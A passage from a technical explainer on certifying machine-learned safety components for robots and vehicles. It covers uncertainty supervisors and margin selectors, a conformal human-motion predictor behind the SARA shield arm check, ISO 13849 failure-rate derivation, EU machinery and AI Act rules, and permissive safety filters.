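| Uncertainty supervisor | one estimate and its uncertainty | replaces the estimate with the worst case if the uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold | uses 0.3 m/s if the uncertainty is acceptable, otherwise 1.6 m/s |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | the same, plus information about the situation | does the same with a threshold that depends on the situation | tolerates more uncertainty when the arm holds a sponge than when it holds a knife |
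| Safety margin selector | the uncertainty of every possible value | picks a value cautious enough to meet a fixed threshold | uses 0.3, 0.9 or 1.6 m/s, depending on what the model can rule out |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | the same, plus information about the situation | picks a value that meets a threshold for the situation | uses 0.3 m/s with the sponge and 0.5 m/s with the knife |

"Uncertainty" here means an upper bound, at a stated level of confidence, on the probability that the estimate is too low. An uncertainty of 100% means that engineers can't tell whether the estimate is too low, so it may still be high enough.

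The uncertainty supervisor is an on-off gate, while the margin selector loosens the limit by degrees. For the arm moving at 1 m/s in the earlier example, approach speeds of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.6 m/s give protective distances of 0.78, 1.14 and 1.56 m. If the model's upper bound on approach speed is 0.9 m/s, the selector still shortens the distance by 42 cm, whereas a supervisor set up for 0.3 m/s would return to the full 1.56 m. The drawer example combined the two methods. It used an upper bound on the lurch, as a margin selector would, and the gate then made a yes-or-no decision from that bound.

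A selector helps less with force limits. The permitted speed depended mainly on whether something solid was behind the person's arm, and a yes-or-no condition has no intermediate value to select. The designers would need a continuous quantity, such as how far the arm can still recoil.

When several quantities are uncertain, designers can split the acceptable uncertainty among them. Three estimates sharing an allowance of one in a million get about one in three million each, so a supervisor falls back to the worst-case value more often. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first, then checking only the resulting distance. This wastes less of the allowance, but the component that calculates the distance must handle distributions correctly.

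### The simulated gains

The simulation covered two vehicles already in a platoon, a column that drives close together under automatic control. Both drove at the same speed, between 60 and 80 km/h. The friction coefficient was 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.64 on wet asphalt, 0.41 on snow and 0.14 on ice, with intermediate values in steps of 0.05. The assumed year had 300 dry days, 100 wet days, 60 days of snow and 5 days of ice. These add up to 465 days, so the numbers only make sense as relative weights.

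A driver supervised the controller half of the time. The acceptable uncertainty was one in 100,000 with supervision and one in a million without.

The researchers simulated the learned model instead of using a real one. They drew its errors from a normal distribution, cut off at friction values of 0.1 and 1.1, with a standard deviation between 0.02 on a perfect road and 0.075 on ice. For the two supervisors, they also added a fixed margin to every estimate and chose the margin that gave the shortest average gap.

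| Rule for the leader's friction | Average gap, 0.1 s reaction time | Average gap, 0.8 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Estimate with one uncertainty for all situations | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

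The best design shortened the gap by 29% with the fast reaction time and by 13% with the slow, human-like one. The reduction was 4.3 metres in both cases, because the estimate affects only the leader's braking distance. The percentage by which a robot could shorten its protective distance would likewise depend on how much of that distance comes from the estimated quantity.

Using a distribution instead of a worst-case value accounts for most of the saving, 2.0 m with the supervisor and 4.0 m with the margin selector. Adapting the threshold to context adds only about 0.3 m to either saving. Groß and colleagues emphasise the benefit of context information in their conclusions, but it has the smaller effect in their results. Under a normal distribution, making the threshold ten times stricter moves the selected value by only half a standard deviation, from about 4.3 to 4.8 standard deviations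 above the estimate.

The model's accuracy matters more. With an estimate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the designs offered no advantage over the worst case. Adding 4.3 standard deviations to 0.9 gives 1.33, which is above the assumed maximum of 1.1.

These gains depend on the controller knowing the model's error distribution exactly, because the simulation computes the uncertainty from the same curve that generates the errors. A one-in-a-million value can be calculated directly from a normal curve, whereas conformal prediction would need 999,999 calibration cases to produce one. If a dirty sensor made one real estimate in ten thousand too low by 0.3, the true uncertainty could be ten times the looser threshold, and the fitted curve would not reflect this. The simulation also measured gaps, not collisions, so it cannot show how often a shortened gap would be too short.

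These thresholds apply to single estimates. Converting them into an hourly rate requires knowing how errors at successive moments depend on each other, which Groß and colleagues list as an open issue. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) addresses part of this problem. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate component that attaches an uncertainty to another model's output, and the paper's version also takes earlier time steps into account. Its uncertainty estimates were less overconfident than those from three simpler ways of combining uncertainties over time. Designers would still have to work out the hourly rate.

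### Situations defined too finely

The adaptive designs need a rule for deciding when more uncertainty is tolerable. Groß and colleagues mention driving at very low speeds, when a rear-end collision does less harm. They also cite a warning in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, that a detailed list of situations must not cause an "inappropriate lowering of the ASIL".

The automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. It depends on how severe the harm could be, how well people could still avert it, and how often the vehicle is in the situation. A severe hazard that is hard to control gets level D if the situation takes up more than 10% of operating time, C if it takes up 1% to 10%, and B if it takes up less than 1%. If a designer divides a situation that takes up 20% of operating time into thirty situations that each take up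 less than 1%, the hazard gets level B in each one instead of level D, although the vehicle is just as dangerous.

The same trick would work in a home, because any accident happens in a rare situation if the situation is described in enough detail. Somebody is in the kitchen for hours every day, but a child rarely kneels to the left of the dishwasher while the robot arm carries a pan.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, raise broader objections to the four designs, pointing out several requirements that Groß and colleagues leave implicit. Someone must be able to establish the worst-case value independently, and the uncertainty must be trustworthy even for unfamiliar inputs, on which learned models can be confidently wrong. The system must also recognise its situation correctly, which is circular if it needs reliable perception to decide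 how far to trust its perception. A switch in the tool holder could avoid this problem for the knife, but there is no comparably simple way to detect a child.

Fenn and colleagues also think that trading a worst-case value for an estimate conflicts with aircraft regulations, which require margins for unforeseeable conditions. A worst-case value often protects against more than the error it was meant for. On dry asphalt, the controller that assumes a friction of 1.1 keeps 6.6 m more distance than it needs, which helps if the follower's brakes are worn or a radar reading arrives late. Repeatedly reducing margins can lead to what aviation calls practical drift, in which a system ends up in a riskier state than anyone approved.

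This objection applies to robots too. While a person stands still, the 0.96 m reserved for their walking also covers a dropped camera frame or a slow brake. Designers may still be able to reduce a margin, but they should first find out what else it protects against.

### Dynamic risk management

The four designs are part of a wider programme at Fraunhofer IESE called dynamic risk management. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme's goal as replacing worst-case assumptions with continuous monitoring of the current risk and the system's own abilities.

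Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe an accident would be in the current situation. It can use a Bayesian network, which combines the probabilities of related events. Capability assessment determines what the system can currently guarantee, given the state of its sensors, the weather and the other machines it works with. Risk control then sets parameters such as a minimum distance or a maximum speed.

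The institute developed conditional safety certificates for capability assessment. Engineers write down in advance which guarantees hold under which conditions, and software checks those conditions during operation with true-or-false logic. In one example, a baling machine takes control of the tractor that pulls it, and the guarantees available from both machines could determine the maximum speed. A home robot's certificate might permit full speed only while its floor scanner works and the kitchen door is shut.

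Schneider and colleagues consider such certificates fairly easy to build to a high safety standard. They are much less optimistic about machine learning and say systems with learned components typically need another channel to take over responsibility for safety. In their layered design, learned risk models may form the outer layers, but a conventional last layer must prevent harm if those models fail.

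However, Schneider and colleagues also propose adjusting the parameters of safe-distance rules during operation, which would let a risk estimate shorten the distance. If that rule is the last layer of protection, the estimate becomes part of the safety function, as with any gate that loosens a limit.

Fraunhofer IESE has applied the approach to mobile warehouse robots with Hitachi. *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (Reich, Gerber and colleagues, 2022) explains that existing safety concepts either separate people and robots completely or stop a robot when its path crosses a worst-case risk area around a worker. Fraunhofer IESE tested the approach in a simulation, where it raised the robots' average speed. The institute predicts a 20% reduction in the robots' movement time when people and robots move in similar directions. This is a favourable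 case, because the worst case assumes that the worker is walking towards the robot.

### Confidence and distance as guides to risk

Groß and colleagues define uncertainty in terms of one specific dangerous error. Robots more often have a general detection confidence, such as 87% that an object is a person. A rise in this number does not by itself justify a smaller safety margin.

Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*. They used a four-legged robot with a camera and a small robot car without one. A vision-language model, which interprets images and describes them in text, labelled the objects in the camera's view and gave each a confidence. Software then drew a keep-out margin around every object. It approved a movement only if the two robots could not collide and every position they could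 reach in the next 1.5 seconds was on walkable floor and outside these margins.

| Object | Detections | Mean confidence | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 456 | 0.870 | 0.91 m |
| Chair | 404 | 0.842 | 3.19 m |
| Cabinet | 113 | 0.613 | 1.00 m |

If the margin had shrunk as confidence rose, people would have had the smallest buffer, even though they were the nearest objects and the only ones that moved.

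The researchers also compared both quantities with a risk score for each decision cycle. The correlation with risk was r = 0.301 for the lowest detection confidence in a cycle and r = −0.607 for the distance to the nearest obstacle. Based on the squares of these correlations, confidence accounts for about 9% of the variation in risk and distance for about 37%.

The first correlation is weak, but its positive sign is more troubling. Higher confidence went with higher risk, the opposite of what a confidence-based margin assumes. This is probably because a person close to the camera is both easy to recognise and easy to hit. Confidence in what an object is does not measure where it is or where it will be a moment later, and the danger depends on both.

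The exact correlations deserve little weight. The 1,953 cycles cover only 65 seconds in four scenes, so there were few independent situations. A single scene in which the robot tracked a person at close range may account for much of the pattern. The risk score also does not count collisions, and if it is calculated partly from distance, the stronger correlation is partly a result of that calculation. But one example is enough to show that high confidence does not by itself justify a smaller margin.

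Dwedar and colleagues still use confidence in one part of their margin, which adds up separate allowances for the robot's size, its position error, perception error, delay and unmodelled effects. Confidence affects only the perception allowance, which also depends on the estimated error in locating the object on the floor. They treated 89 detections without a usable confidence value as maximally uncertain instead of discarding them.

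Keeping a distance from obstacles is not enough either. At a stairwell there was no obstacle to avoid, and only the requirement to stay on walkable floor prevented the system from approving a path towards the stairs.

### Adjusting margins by degree

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for safety modules that are separate from a robot's main model and that adjust margins gradually. If a monitor outputs the region where an object might be, another module can widen the margin only in the uncertain direction, whereas a monitor that reduces everything it measures to one score only lets the robot go or stop. In one of the paper's examples, the margin is 8 cm along one axis and 2 cm along the other.

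In another example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while still holding the pan. Under a graded rule, the robot increases its clearance from 0.3 to 1.0 m, slows down and heads for a more distant place to put the pan. It stops only if it cannot keep that clearance. An on-off gate can likewise create a hazard if it suddenly returns the robot to the fallback limit in the middle of a task.

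The distances in Kim and colleagues' position paper are illustrative. The platoon simulation gives the idea some quantitative support, since the margin selector saved twice as much distance as the on-off supervisor. Other researchers have increased margins when the members of an ensemble disagree more.

Grading the limit demands more of the statistics, because the distribution must be correct wherever the selector might pick a value. A supervisor only has to check whether the uncertainty of one estimate is below the threshold. But a graded limit is loosened to some degree most of the time, so gate-conditional coverage is close to marginal coverage. Misses can still cluster where the margin is smallest.

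The size of an error also matters more when a selector shortens a protective distance below the fallback limit. In the pan example, the robot adds clearance to a normal limit, so an error may still leave it with the usual 0.3 m. A selector that shortens the distance has no such reserve, and a conformal guarantee would not limit the size of its errors.

Kim and colleagues want safety modules to share no parameters or training objectives with the model they monitor, and as little training data as possible. They concede that this is difficult when the modules are large pretrained models, because models from different companies often learn from overlapping data. Such a monitor could fail to detect a half-hidden child that the model it checks also missed.

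## A camera-based human motion predictor for a robot arm

The platoon simulation gave the controller an exact description of its model's errors. Nobody has such a description for an arm that works beside a person, so developers have to measure the errors on recordings of real movement. In 2026, a research team supported by the American divisions of Toyota and Volkswagen measured them for a system that forecasts a person's movements from camera images. Conformal prediction turns each forecast into a region that should contain the body, and the arm keeps moving only while it could still stop before reaching that region. The team also converted the forecast errors into a rate of 9.5 dangerous failures per ten million hours, which is just inside the range for PL d.

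### Stopping before contact

The forecasts feed into SARA shield, a program that checks an arm's movements before the arm makes them. The check runs in every control cycle (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*).

1. The program plans the next short piece of the movement, followed by braking to a standstill along the same path.
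2. It works out all the space the arm could occupy until it stands still.
3. It works out all the space each part of the person's body could reach in the same time.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm makes the movement. If they do, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the check in the previous cycle.

The arm starts at rest and moves only when it has a verified way to stop, so it cannot hit anyone while moving if step 3 is right. SARA shield can also allow contacts with too little energy to injure someone, but the 2026 team counted every contact after a passed check as a dangerous failure.

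The check acts as a gate and runs 250 times a second. If it passes and a contact follows, that is a false opening. An unnecessary stop is a false closing, and these are common if step 3 assumes that people can move quickly in any direction.

Even with that assumption, checking every movement is better than stopping the robot whenever someone comes near. In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues compared an earlier check of this kind with fixed safety zones in a user study over three days. The robot spent 36% less time stopped with the check than with the fixed zones.

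Both groups tracked people with motion-capture systems, which are far more accurate than ordinary cameras but impractical in a kitchen. Thumm and colleagues also assume that the error and delay in measuring a person's pose never exceed known bounds. A neural network that finds people in camera images has no such maximum error. The 2026 system replaces the fixed bound with one that should hold with a stated probability, which makes the rest of the safety argument statistical.

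### From camera images to spheres

In the main evaluation, two cameras film a person at 25 frames per second. A neural network marks 13 joints in each image and gives a covariance for each joint, which describes how large its position error is likely to be in each direction. Software combines the two views into 3D joint positions. A second network uses the last 50 poses (two seconds) to forecast the next ten (0.4 seconds). The system propagates the covariances through to the forecast.

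The researchers used conformal prediction to turn these forecasts into bounds, with the forecast error relative to the predicted uncertainty as the nonconformity score. They set a separate threshold for each joint and each forecast step, aiming for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. Separate thresholds make sense because a wrist can move further than a hip, and both are harder to predict 0.4 seconds ahead than 0.04 seconds ahead.

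The threshold and covariance for each predicted joint give the radius of a sphere around it. To cover a forearm, the software joins the spheres at the elbow and wrist into a capsule and adds the thickness of the limb, taken from a German standard of body measurements. Between forecast steps, the spheres grow at 2 m/s so that the check has no gaps in time.

This is a margin selector like those in the platoon study, because the spheres grow with the networks' uncertainty until the arm has to stop.

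The researchers compared their spheres with a model based on ISO 13855, the standard that specifies how fast designers must assume people approach a machine. That model does not account for how the person is moving. It starts with a sphere around the last measured position of each joint and expands the radius at 2 m/s, a little faster than the 1.6 m/s used earlier for walking. After 0.4 seconds, the radius has grown by 80 cm, even if the person is standing still.

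### Reusing old forecasts when the input looks unfamiliar

Two out-of-distribution monitors check the pipeline's inputs, one for the images and one for the sequence of poses. Each estimates how much a network's output would change if its weights changed in ways that the training data did not rule out. For inputs similar to the training data, the output would hardly change. The researchers set the thresholds so that about 90% of calibration inputs pass.

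Each rejected image leaves the arm without a forecast for two seconds, because the motion network needs 50 valid poses in a row. If the monitor rejected 5% of images at random, the arm would have no forecast 92.3% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

If the monitor rejects the current image, the software discards the measured pose and uses the pose it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new motion forecast only if the last three poses all came from valid images, which prevents it from basing forecasts on its own predictions indefinitely. Until that condition is met, it keeps using the previous forecast, which runs out after ten frames.

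On the test recordings, reuse lowered the share of unusable pose sequences from 16.6% to 12.6% and raised the average forecast error by only 1.9%. The original 16.6% is far below the calculated 92.3%, so rejected images evidently come in runs rather than at random, and reuse solves a smaller problem than the calculation suggests. Even with reuse, the pipeline had a valid motion forecast only 74.7% of the time. Without one, the arm would have to brake or rely on a cruder limit.

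Reuse also weakens the guarantee. The researchers acknowledge that they did not calibrate the conformal thresholds on reused forecasts, and argue that an old forecast is at least more likely to resemble the calibration data than an unfamiliar image is. That is reasonable if a reflection spoiled the image, but much less so if the image was unfamiliar because the person had just slipped, since the system would then assume for a moment that they were still walking. A 1.9% rise in average error is little help in judging such cases, because safety depends on the largest errors.

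The monitors caught few wrong forecasts. Filtering out unfamiliar inputs removed two of the 436 forecasts in which at least one joint left its sphere. The calculated dangerous failure rate rose slightly, from 9.48 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.50 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the filter discarded at least as large a share of the good forecasts as of the bad ones.

Yet the same monitors did well in a conventional test of OOD detection. Given the human recordings and a dataset of tigers, the image monitor scored a random tiger image as stranger than a random human one 99.8% of the time. The motion monitor did nearly as well with pose sequences in scrambled order. The 436 failures instead involved ordinary-looking movements that the network forecast badly, which neither test covered. A gate that relied on these monitors to detect bad forecasts would have stayed open for almost all of these failures.

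### Smaller spheres and more misses

The researchers used Human3.6M, a set of motion-capture recordings of actors performing everyday activities in a laboratory. They trained on recordings of five people, calibrated on half the recordings of a sixth and tested on those of a seventh. The table also gives the radius of a sphere with the median volume, because the arm's freedom to move depends on distances.

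| Model of the person | Missed joint positions per million | Median volume | Corresponding radius | Dangerous failures per ten million hours (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 | 5 | 0.686 m³ | 55 cm | 1.6 |
| Conformal, one threshold for all joints and steps | 1 | 0.413 m³ | 46 cm | 0.19 |
| Conformal, separate thresholds | 160 | 0.090 m³ | 28 cm | 9.5 |
| Covariance alone, without conformal calibration | 6,800 | 0.011 m³ | 14 cm | 161,000 |

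The median volume with separate thresholds is 7.6 times smaller than under the ISO 13855 model, which amounts to only halving the radius.

Halving the radius of the sphere around a person's hand can let the arm keep working when it would otherwise brake. Suppose an arm passes 40 cm from the hand of someone stirring a pot. With a radius of 55 cm, the sphere reaches the arm and the arm brakes. With a radius of 28 cm, 12 cm are left for the thickness of the hand and the arm, which may be enough for the arm to continue. The forecast also shifts the centre of the sphere. If the person is pulling their hand back, the sphere moves away with it, whereas the ISO 13855 sphere grows around the hand's earlier position.

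The researchers measured the volume of the spheres, not the robot's speed or stopping time, so we don't know how much faster an arm would finish its work. Pereira and colleagues got their 36% reduction by replacing fixed zones with a check on every movement, so it doesn't show the effect of smaller spheres.

The smaller spheres miss 32 times as many joint positions as the ISO 13855 model, and their upper limit on dangerous failures is about six times as high. They are less safe than that worst-case model, but the researchers accepted this because the result stays under the limit for PL d.

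The row without conformal calibration is the best evidence for the method. For this row, the researchers trusted the network's covariances and assumed normally distributed errors, much as the platoon study did. The spheres had half the radius of the calibrated ones, and the calculated rate rose to 0.016 dangerous failures an hour, or one in about 62 hours. That is roughly 17,000 times the rate with calibration, which shows how badly wrong a reasonable-looking error distribution can be in the tails.

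The single-threshold version deserves more attention than it gets. It applies the same threshold to every joint and step, which makes it overcautious for most of them. Its median sphere is still smaller than the ISO 13855 one, and its failure limit is about eight times lower. But the spheres become very large when the network's uncertainty is high. The largest 5% exceed 6.4 m³, twice the corresponding ISO 13855 figure, so the arm would sometimes stop for people well out of reach.

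Skilful forecasting probably explains only part of the gain. Given perfect measurements of past poses, the final network's predictions for 0.4 seconds ahead were off by 6.9 cm on average. Assuming that the person stays still gives an average error of 8.8 cm in published comparisons, although these use 22 joints instead of 13. The ISO 13855 model allows for 80 cm because it assumes that people move at 2 m/s. Most of the difference between that allowance and the learned bound seems to arise because people rarely move that fast, which a much simpler model could also take into account.

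### Deriving the dangerous failure rate

A miss rate per joint position cannot be compared with a safety standard, so the researchers convert it by separating two events. Event F is a wrong forecast, in which at least one joint leaves its sphere during the 0.4 seconds. Event D is a dangerous failure, in which the check passes but the arm still touches the person.

If every joint stays in its sphere and the spheres do not meet the arm's path, there can be no contact. A dangerous failure therefore requires a wrong forecast, and the probability of D is the probability of F times the probability of D given F. Multiplying by the number of checks in an hour gives

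PFHD = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

| Factor | How the researchers obtained it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | one check every 4 milliseconds | 900,000 per hour |
| P(F) | wrong forecasts on the test person's recordings | at most 0.013 |
| P(D given F) | 4 contacts in 265 billion simulated placements | at most 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The product is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is the published figure.

P(F) is much higher than the miss rate of 1.6 in 10,000 because each forecast contains 130 positions (13 joints at ten moments), and a single miss makes the whole forecast wrong. The 1.3% is evidently already an upper confidence limit rather than the raw share of wrong forecasts, since the product matches the published figure only if the 1.3% is read that way.

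To obtain the last factor, the researchers replayed the wrong forecasts in a simulation. Each time, they placed the person at a random position and angle within 10 m of the robot, with the arm at a random point in a recorded pick-and-place movement. They counted how often the arm touched the person after the check had passed.

Four contacts in 265 billion trials is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but a count that small could be low by chance. The researchers wanted 99.999% confidence in the final result, so they used 99.9995% confidence for each of the two estimated factors. At that level, four observed contacts are compatible with an expected number of up to about 21.5. Dividing 21.5 by 265 billion gives an upper bound on the rate of 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹.

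The same multiplication gives the published rate for the single threshold. For the ISO 13855 model, it gives 1.2 per ten million hours instead of the published 1.6, but the ranking doesn't change.

This derivation avoids two mistakes that are easy to make with conformal guarantees. It counts only failures that occur while the gate is open, rather than using overall coverage as a measure of safety. It also accounts for the overlap between consecutive forecasts, which share 49 of their 50 input poses. The researchers measured how strongly wrong forecasts cluster in time and reduced their sample size accordingly before calculating the limit on P(F). Clustering can't make the product too low either, because summing the chance of failure over all 900,000 checks counts a failure more than once if it lasts for several checks.

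Conformal prediction determines the size of the spheres, but the failure rate behind the final number comes from an ordinary test of those spheres on other recordings. This is useful because the conformal guarantee strictly applies only to more recordings of the person used for calibration. The calculation uses the failures observed on the test person, so it already includes the excess of 1.6 over the target of 1 in 10,000.

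### How much the figure can bear

The upper limit for PL d is one in a million per hour, so 0.95 in a million is 5% below it. A fifth contact among the 265 billion placements would have raised the result to about 1.03 in a million, above the limit.

The result is less fragile than that suggests. Without the allowance for chance, the four observed contacts give a rate of about 1.8 in ten million. The researchers could also simulate ten times as many placements. If that produced 40 contacts, the upper limit would fall to about a third of its present value. The extra simulations would require only computing time, and they would add no new information about how people move.

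The weak points are the simulation's assumptions. Given the upper limit on P(F), the forecasts could be wrong for up to 47 seconds in every hour. The rate is still low because a wrong forecast has less than a one in ten billion chance of leading to contact. Nearly all of the claimed safety therefore comes from the simulated placements.

Those placements assume that forecast errors are independent of the robot. The actors in Human3.6M were not working beside an arm, and the simulation combines their movements with the robot's at random. A real arm can hide a person's hand from the camera just as the two come close. People also flinch, or grab for an object that the gripper is about to drop. If forecasts go wrong more often at close range, the true rate could be far higher than the product of the two factors.

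The simulation also replays the same 436 wrong forecasts, an average of about 600 million times each. This allows a very precise estimate of how dangerous those errors are. But if the one test person never lunged to catch a falling glass, running more placements won't show how the system handles that movement.

Fast movements are also missing because the researchers removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s, the maximum speed the ISO 13855 model assumes. This simplifies the comparison and probably favours that model, which would have missed some of those movements. A hand pulled quickly away from a hot pan can exceed 2 m/s, so the calculated rates exclude some of the movements that are hardest to forecast.

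The effect of exposure is easier to predict. In the simulation, the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per operating hour, which may be realistic for a factory worker who occasionally fetches a part. Someone cooking beside a robot might be in its path for 23 minutes an hour, which would presumably raise the chance of contact about tenfold. The upper limit would then be 9.5 in a million, within the range for PL b, two levels below the target. Even the estimate without the allowance for luck would exceed one in a million.

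Testing on one person also reveals little about how the miss rate varies between people. A miss rate 60% above the target is fairly small for somebody the system had never seen, and somewhat encouraging. But the statistical correction for overlapping forecasts only covers variation over time in one person's recordings, so it can't estimate what would happen with a toddler or a wheelchair user. Calibration for different people and homes is a separate problem. The pipeline also assumes that exactly one person is present, and treats an image with nobody in it as unfamiliar.

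The researchers tested the system on a real Franka Emika arm, with a person approaching while the arm was working. In every test, the arm stopped completely before the person could reach it. But this setup used a single depth camera instead of two ordinary cameras, so the calculated failure rate does not directly apply to it.

With a powerful graphics card, the whole calculation took a median of 66 milliseconds, longer than the 40 milliseconds between camera images. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 13 cm in 66 milliseconds. As with the protective distance, a safety assessment would have to use the longest possible delay. The researchers list real-time guarantees as future work.

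### What certification requires beyond a failure rate

The researchers describe their rate as necessary but not sufficient for PL d. ISO 13849-1 limits the dangerous failure rate of a complete safety function, from the sensor to the brakes. If forecast errors account for 9.5 in ten million, only 0.5 in ten million is left for failures of the cameras, the computer, the wiring and the arm's own controller.

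The standard also sorts control architectures into categories. In Category 3, which designers commonly combine with PL d in robots, no single fault may disable the safety function. A typical design has two channels that can each stop the machine, but the motion predictor has only one. If its computer freezes or a network produces meaningless output, nothing else determines where the person is, so the researchers conclude that the predictor cannot meet Category 3 on its own.

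Diagnostics have to find faults before the faults cause harm. The standard uses diagnostic coverage, the proportion of dangerous failures that the system's self-checks detect. It is easy to test whether they detect a broken wire, but harder to test whether they detect a loose camera mount that has tilted by two degrees, because the images look normal while every position in them is slightly wrong. An OOD monitor could serve as a self-check for a learned model, but one that removes two of 436 wrong forecasts would add almost nothing to diagnostic coverage for that kind of error.

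A second channel helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time and for the same reason as the first. Two cameras on one power supply can lose power together, and two networks trained on the same data can fail on the same inputs. Designers would do better to pair the camera system with a sensor that works differently, such as a laser scanner or a touch-sensitive skin on the arm. The researchers also suggest combining different kinds of sensors.

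The remaining requirement fits learned models least well. Random faults, such as a worn relay, affect one robot at a time, and a failure rate per hour describes them well. Systematic faults are built into the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers control them through specifications, reviews and tests, because a low average failure rate doesn't protect a household that triggers the same software error every evening.

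A forecasting error on an unusual gait is closer to a systematic fault than to a random hardware failure such as a worn relay. Every robot with the same network would make the same error, and a person with that gait would be exposed to it all day. The figure of 9.5 in ten million is an average, so it would not describe that person's risk.

A certified product can still use a learned predictor that doesn't meet all of these requirements, for example to slow the arm earlier than a conventional safety system would, so that the conventional system rarely has to intervene. But this leaves the speed and force limits unchanged. A predictor used to shorten the minimum distance between the arm and a person has to meet all of the requirements.

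### The EU Machinery Regulation

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive and treat some learned safety components as a separate class. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a guide from a French organisation for occupational safety, lists vision systems that detect humans among the AI devices that can affect a machine's safety.

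Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machinery themselves. The summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Another is machinery with such systems built in.

Whether the motion predictor belongs in these categories depends on two words that the Regulation does not define. The predictor's networks stop learning before the robot leaves the laboratory, so they don't evolve in the everyday sense. But Intertek (2025) notes that nearly all learned models in machines stop learning before use, and that the wording could cover either only models that keep learning in use or all trained models.

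Intertek favours the broader reading because the behaviour evolved during training and appears in operation. This reading would require outside assessment even for frozen networks and ensembles. However, Intertek sells assessments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and "self-evolving" is an odd description of a model that no longer changes. But the narrower reading would exempt almost every learned safety component now in use, leaving the category nearly empty. IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission has released draft chapters of an official guide, which may still change.

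A second law, the EU's AI Act, was due to apply its general requirements for high-risk AI to learned safety components in machinery as well. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus and in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the direct scope of those requirements. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover areas such as risk and data management, logging, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

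For about a year and a half, the Machinery Regulation will apply without its specific AI requirements. In the meantime, once standards written for the AI Act are officially referenced, manufacturers can comply with them to gain a presumption of conformity. EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation, though the regulation's general safety requirements apply in full.

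Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They describe a hypothetical forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, leaving no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. This kind of failure is the hardest to reconstruct in a learned system. Ståhl and Romani's complaint about the delay extends beyond machinery, because the omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products to August 2028.

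The European Union also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety function to components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The explanatory text excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as convenience or "performance optimisation". A manufacturer could argue that a gate falls outside the definition because it exists to make the robot faster, while the fallback limit provides the safety.

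That argument should fail, because the definition also includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers health and safety, and a gate that opens when it shouldn't endangers both. A lawyer might still deny that a wrong forecast from correctly working software is a malfunction.

It is less clear that any of these machinery rules would apply to a robot in a private home. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. This exclusion clearly covers a robot vacuum cleaner. But if a mobile robot has an arm strong enough to lift a pot, its maker could class it as an appliance and an inspector could
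 class it as a machine. The classification would determine whether an outside body has to examine the model that sets how close the arm may come to a person.

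## Certifying a safety filter only where its predictions are trusted

SARA shield, the program that stopped the arm in the previous section, is a safety filter. A safety filter checks every action that the robot's main program proposes and either lets it through or replaces it with a safe one. When SARA shield replaces an action, it always brakes, while other filters can steer the robot away or change the action slightly.

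A safety filter that guards against every movement a person could make will intervene often. One that ignores movements that seem unlikely will intervene less, but it is safe only if it is right about which movements are unlikely. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) presents a way to certify this more permissive kind of filter. The method identifies the situations in which the robot probably predicts the person correctly, measures the filter's failure rate in those situations, and relies on the filter only there.

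### How a learned filter decides

The filter needs a number that describes how safe a situation is, taking into account what could happen next. Hu defines it as

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_o V(x′) }

where x is the current state, including the positions and speeds of robot and person, and g(x) is the current safety margin, which is negative in a collision. The robot's next action is u, the other person's is o, and x′ is the state that results. V(x) is therefore the smallest margin the robot could still guarantee if it reacted as well as possible to someone who moved as dangerously as possible. The filter lets an action through if V would still be at least δ afterwards, where δ is a small reserve. Otherwise it takes the safest action it knows.

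Computers can calculate V on a grid of states, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this is practical only up to about seven variables. With more variables, developers train a neural network to approximate V. The network can be wrong, so the guarantee is lost.

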